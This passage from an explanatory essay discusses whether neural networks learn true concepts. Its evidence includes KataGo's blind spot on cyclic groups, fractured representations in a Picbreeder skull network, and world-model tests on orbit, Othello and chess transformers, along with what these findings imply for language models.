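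In the forum discussion with Wu, one participant considered KataGo strong evidence against the hypothesis, because liberties are a clear concept in a game with simple rules and so ought to be a natural abstraction if anything is. KataGo seems instead to have learned an approximation that matches the real concept almost everywhere in normal play but differs enough for a person to exploit.

One reply was that a network could learn either of two simple concepts. The set of all empty points next to a group is more elegant mathematically, but a running total passed from stone to stone needs less memory, and training on ordinary games does little to favor the set.

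Another participant drew the opposite conclusion and saw adversarial play as a continuation of the same learning process, now aimed at the errors that remain. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence, which are a fair test of this view and give it little support. The network learned to beat each attack it trained on but kept losing to new kinds of loop. Training on more varied attacks might still move it towards the right concept.

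Different Go networks have converged on the same mistake. Wu tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program built on AlphaZero's method, and all three badly misjudged loops, as KataGo does. The team behind the cyclic adversary also pointed to a video that appears to show the Chinese programs Golaxy and FineArt making the same error, though the team hadn't confirmed it at the time.

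This supports the part of the hypothesis that says learners converge, but it counts against the assumption that they converge on the correct concept, because they can also converge on a shortcut. However, these programs are only partly independent, since they were trained separately but by much the same method. Learners that differed more might not share the error.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become larger and more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even across different designs and kinds of data. Even if this is true, agreement between models wouldn't show that they are right. Comparing models on ordinary Go positions would also reveal little about how they represent loops, because hardly any of those positions contain one.

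### Good results from disorganised internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network can perform perfectly and still be badly organised inside. Its main example is a small network that draws a skull. The network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows its response to every possible input. This network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing which ones to keep. Kumar and colleagues then used standard training to teach a second network with the same layout to draw the same picture.

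The two skulls look the same, but the networks generate them differently. In the original, symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the copy, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internal structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network encode what should be one regularity, and entangled because features that should be independent interfere with one another.

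Kumar and colleagues see signs of the same problem in large models. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 gets such sums right. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may have merged its separate ways of adding, or that its training may just have covered more cases.

KataGo's uneven progress on loops looks similar, because training on one kind of loop often didn't help with the next. But this evidence comes from its play, and nobody has shown that its internals are fractured the way the skull network's are. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* recalled a more direct hint from Leela Zero. Its input uses 0 or 1 to show which player receives komi, the points that compensate White for moving second. When people tried values in between, the smaller networks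 tended to give reasonable scores, while some of the later, larger ones gave nonsense.

One skull is an extreme case, since training on a single picture does little to teach a network that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a more unified representation. Some evidence also suggests that ordinary training can organise a network well. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers trained on sequences from several independent sources represented each source separately, even when they had room to represent every combination. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), representations and predictions improved together during training, though the paper doesn't establish that one caused the other.

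Sheppard and colleagues tried directly to make a network's representations more regular. They trained a second network to compress the first one's activations, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress. On division modulo 97, the median run grokked in about a twelfth as many steps as with weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) alone, counting only the first network's training steps. The result suggests that more regular representations help a network generalise sooner, at least on a task where one rule covers everything.

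### Testing for a model of the world

A network that predicts well may not have learned the system that produced its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for this by giving a trained network new tasks that depend on the same system. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict gravitational forces and fitted a formula to its predictions. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed with each of the five samples of solar systems.

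In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the experiment's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated codes, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and Newton's law depends on accurate distances. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates, added noise during training to make the predictions stable, and let the network use only the most recent positions. With these changes, the network represented Newtonian forces. When it could use a longer history, it instead fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had.

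So the original failure wasn't inevitable. But limiting the network to recent positions gives it part of the answer, because those positions alone are enough to apply Newton's law. Someone who doesn't already know the law may not know which limit to impose.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on networks that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. When they trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right. Wu's warning about yardsticks applies here, since the networks had trained only to predict the next move, which didn't require knowing the whole board.

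Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for outright errors. They trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves, then had each one play Black against opponents that made only legal moves but tried to provoke an illegal reply. All 24 could be made to fail. These are the results for one that had trained on ten million random games:

| How the opponent chose its moves | Games with an illegal reply |
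|---|---|
| The network's own most probable legal move | 17.2% |
| At random | 67.3% |
| To make a probe misread the board as badly as possible | 54.1% |
| To make an illegal reply as probable as possible | 97.2% |

As with KataGo, the failure rate depends heavily on who chooses the positions. In the third row, confusing the probe caused fewer illegal moves than playing at random. It should have caused more if the network relied on the board that the probe reads. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks this board has no causal role in predicting the next move.

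These networks must infer where the pieces are from the moves alone, whereas engines such as Leela and KataGo take the board position as input. The illegal moves are therefore weak evidence about chess engines, but they show that a language-style network can follow the rules in most ordinary games without having fully learned them.

### What carries over to language and vision models

The gap between average accuracy and accuracy on rare cases isn't specific to games. Training any network to reduce its average error does little to correct a mistake that rarely affects that average. Networks outside games also share mistakes. Images altered to fool one vision network often fool others, so agreement between models with similar training is weak evidence that they are right.

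Errors are much easier to establish in games because the rules are exact. When KataGo loses a loop, the capture proves that its evaluation was wrong. Arithmetic errors and illegal chess moves can be identified with the same certainty, but most errors in language and images can't. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4o's image generator for a man with an extra thumb and got one every time, while the same request for an ape always failed. They interpret this as a sign that the model has two separate procedures for drawing hands. The model could also have one procedure and have seen too few pictures of ape hands to apply it well, and the images alone don't show which explanation is right.

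Rules also make these errors easier to fix. KataGo can start from a position with a loop that someone has set up, play the game out and learn from the result. For most questions people ask a language model, someone has to supply or check the answer.

The self-play part of the explanation applies least to language models. KataGo's misjudgements help keep dangerous loops out of its training games, but a language model first trains on text that people wrote, so its mistakes don't determine which examples it gets. Its mistakes do affect the examples when it trains on its own output, though it usually isn't playing against a copy of itself with the same blind spot.

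The effect of a single objective is harder to predict. A Go network trains to win, so training corrects a flawed concept of liberties only when the flaw changes the result of a game. A language model meets addition in recipes, accounts and physics problems, and each gives it another chance to correct a faulty method. But Kumar and colleagues argue that this variety can also do harm. A model that trains on calculus before its arithmetic is reliable may develop a separate way of doing arithmetic just for calculus, and improving one wouldn't improve the other.
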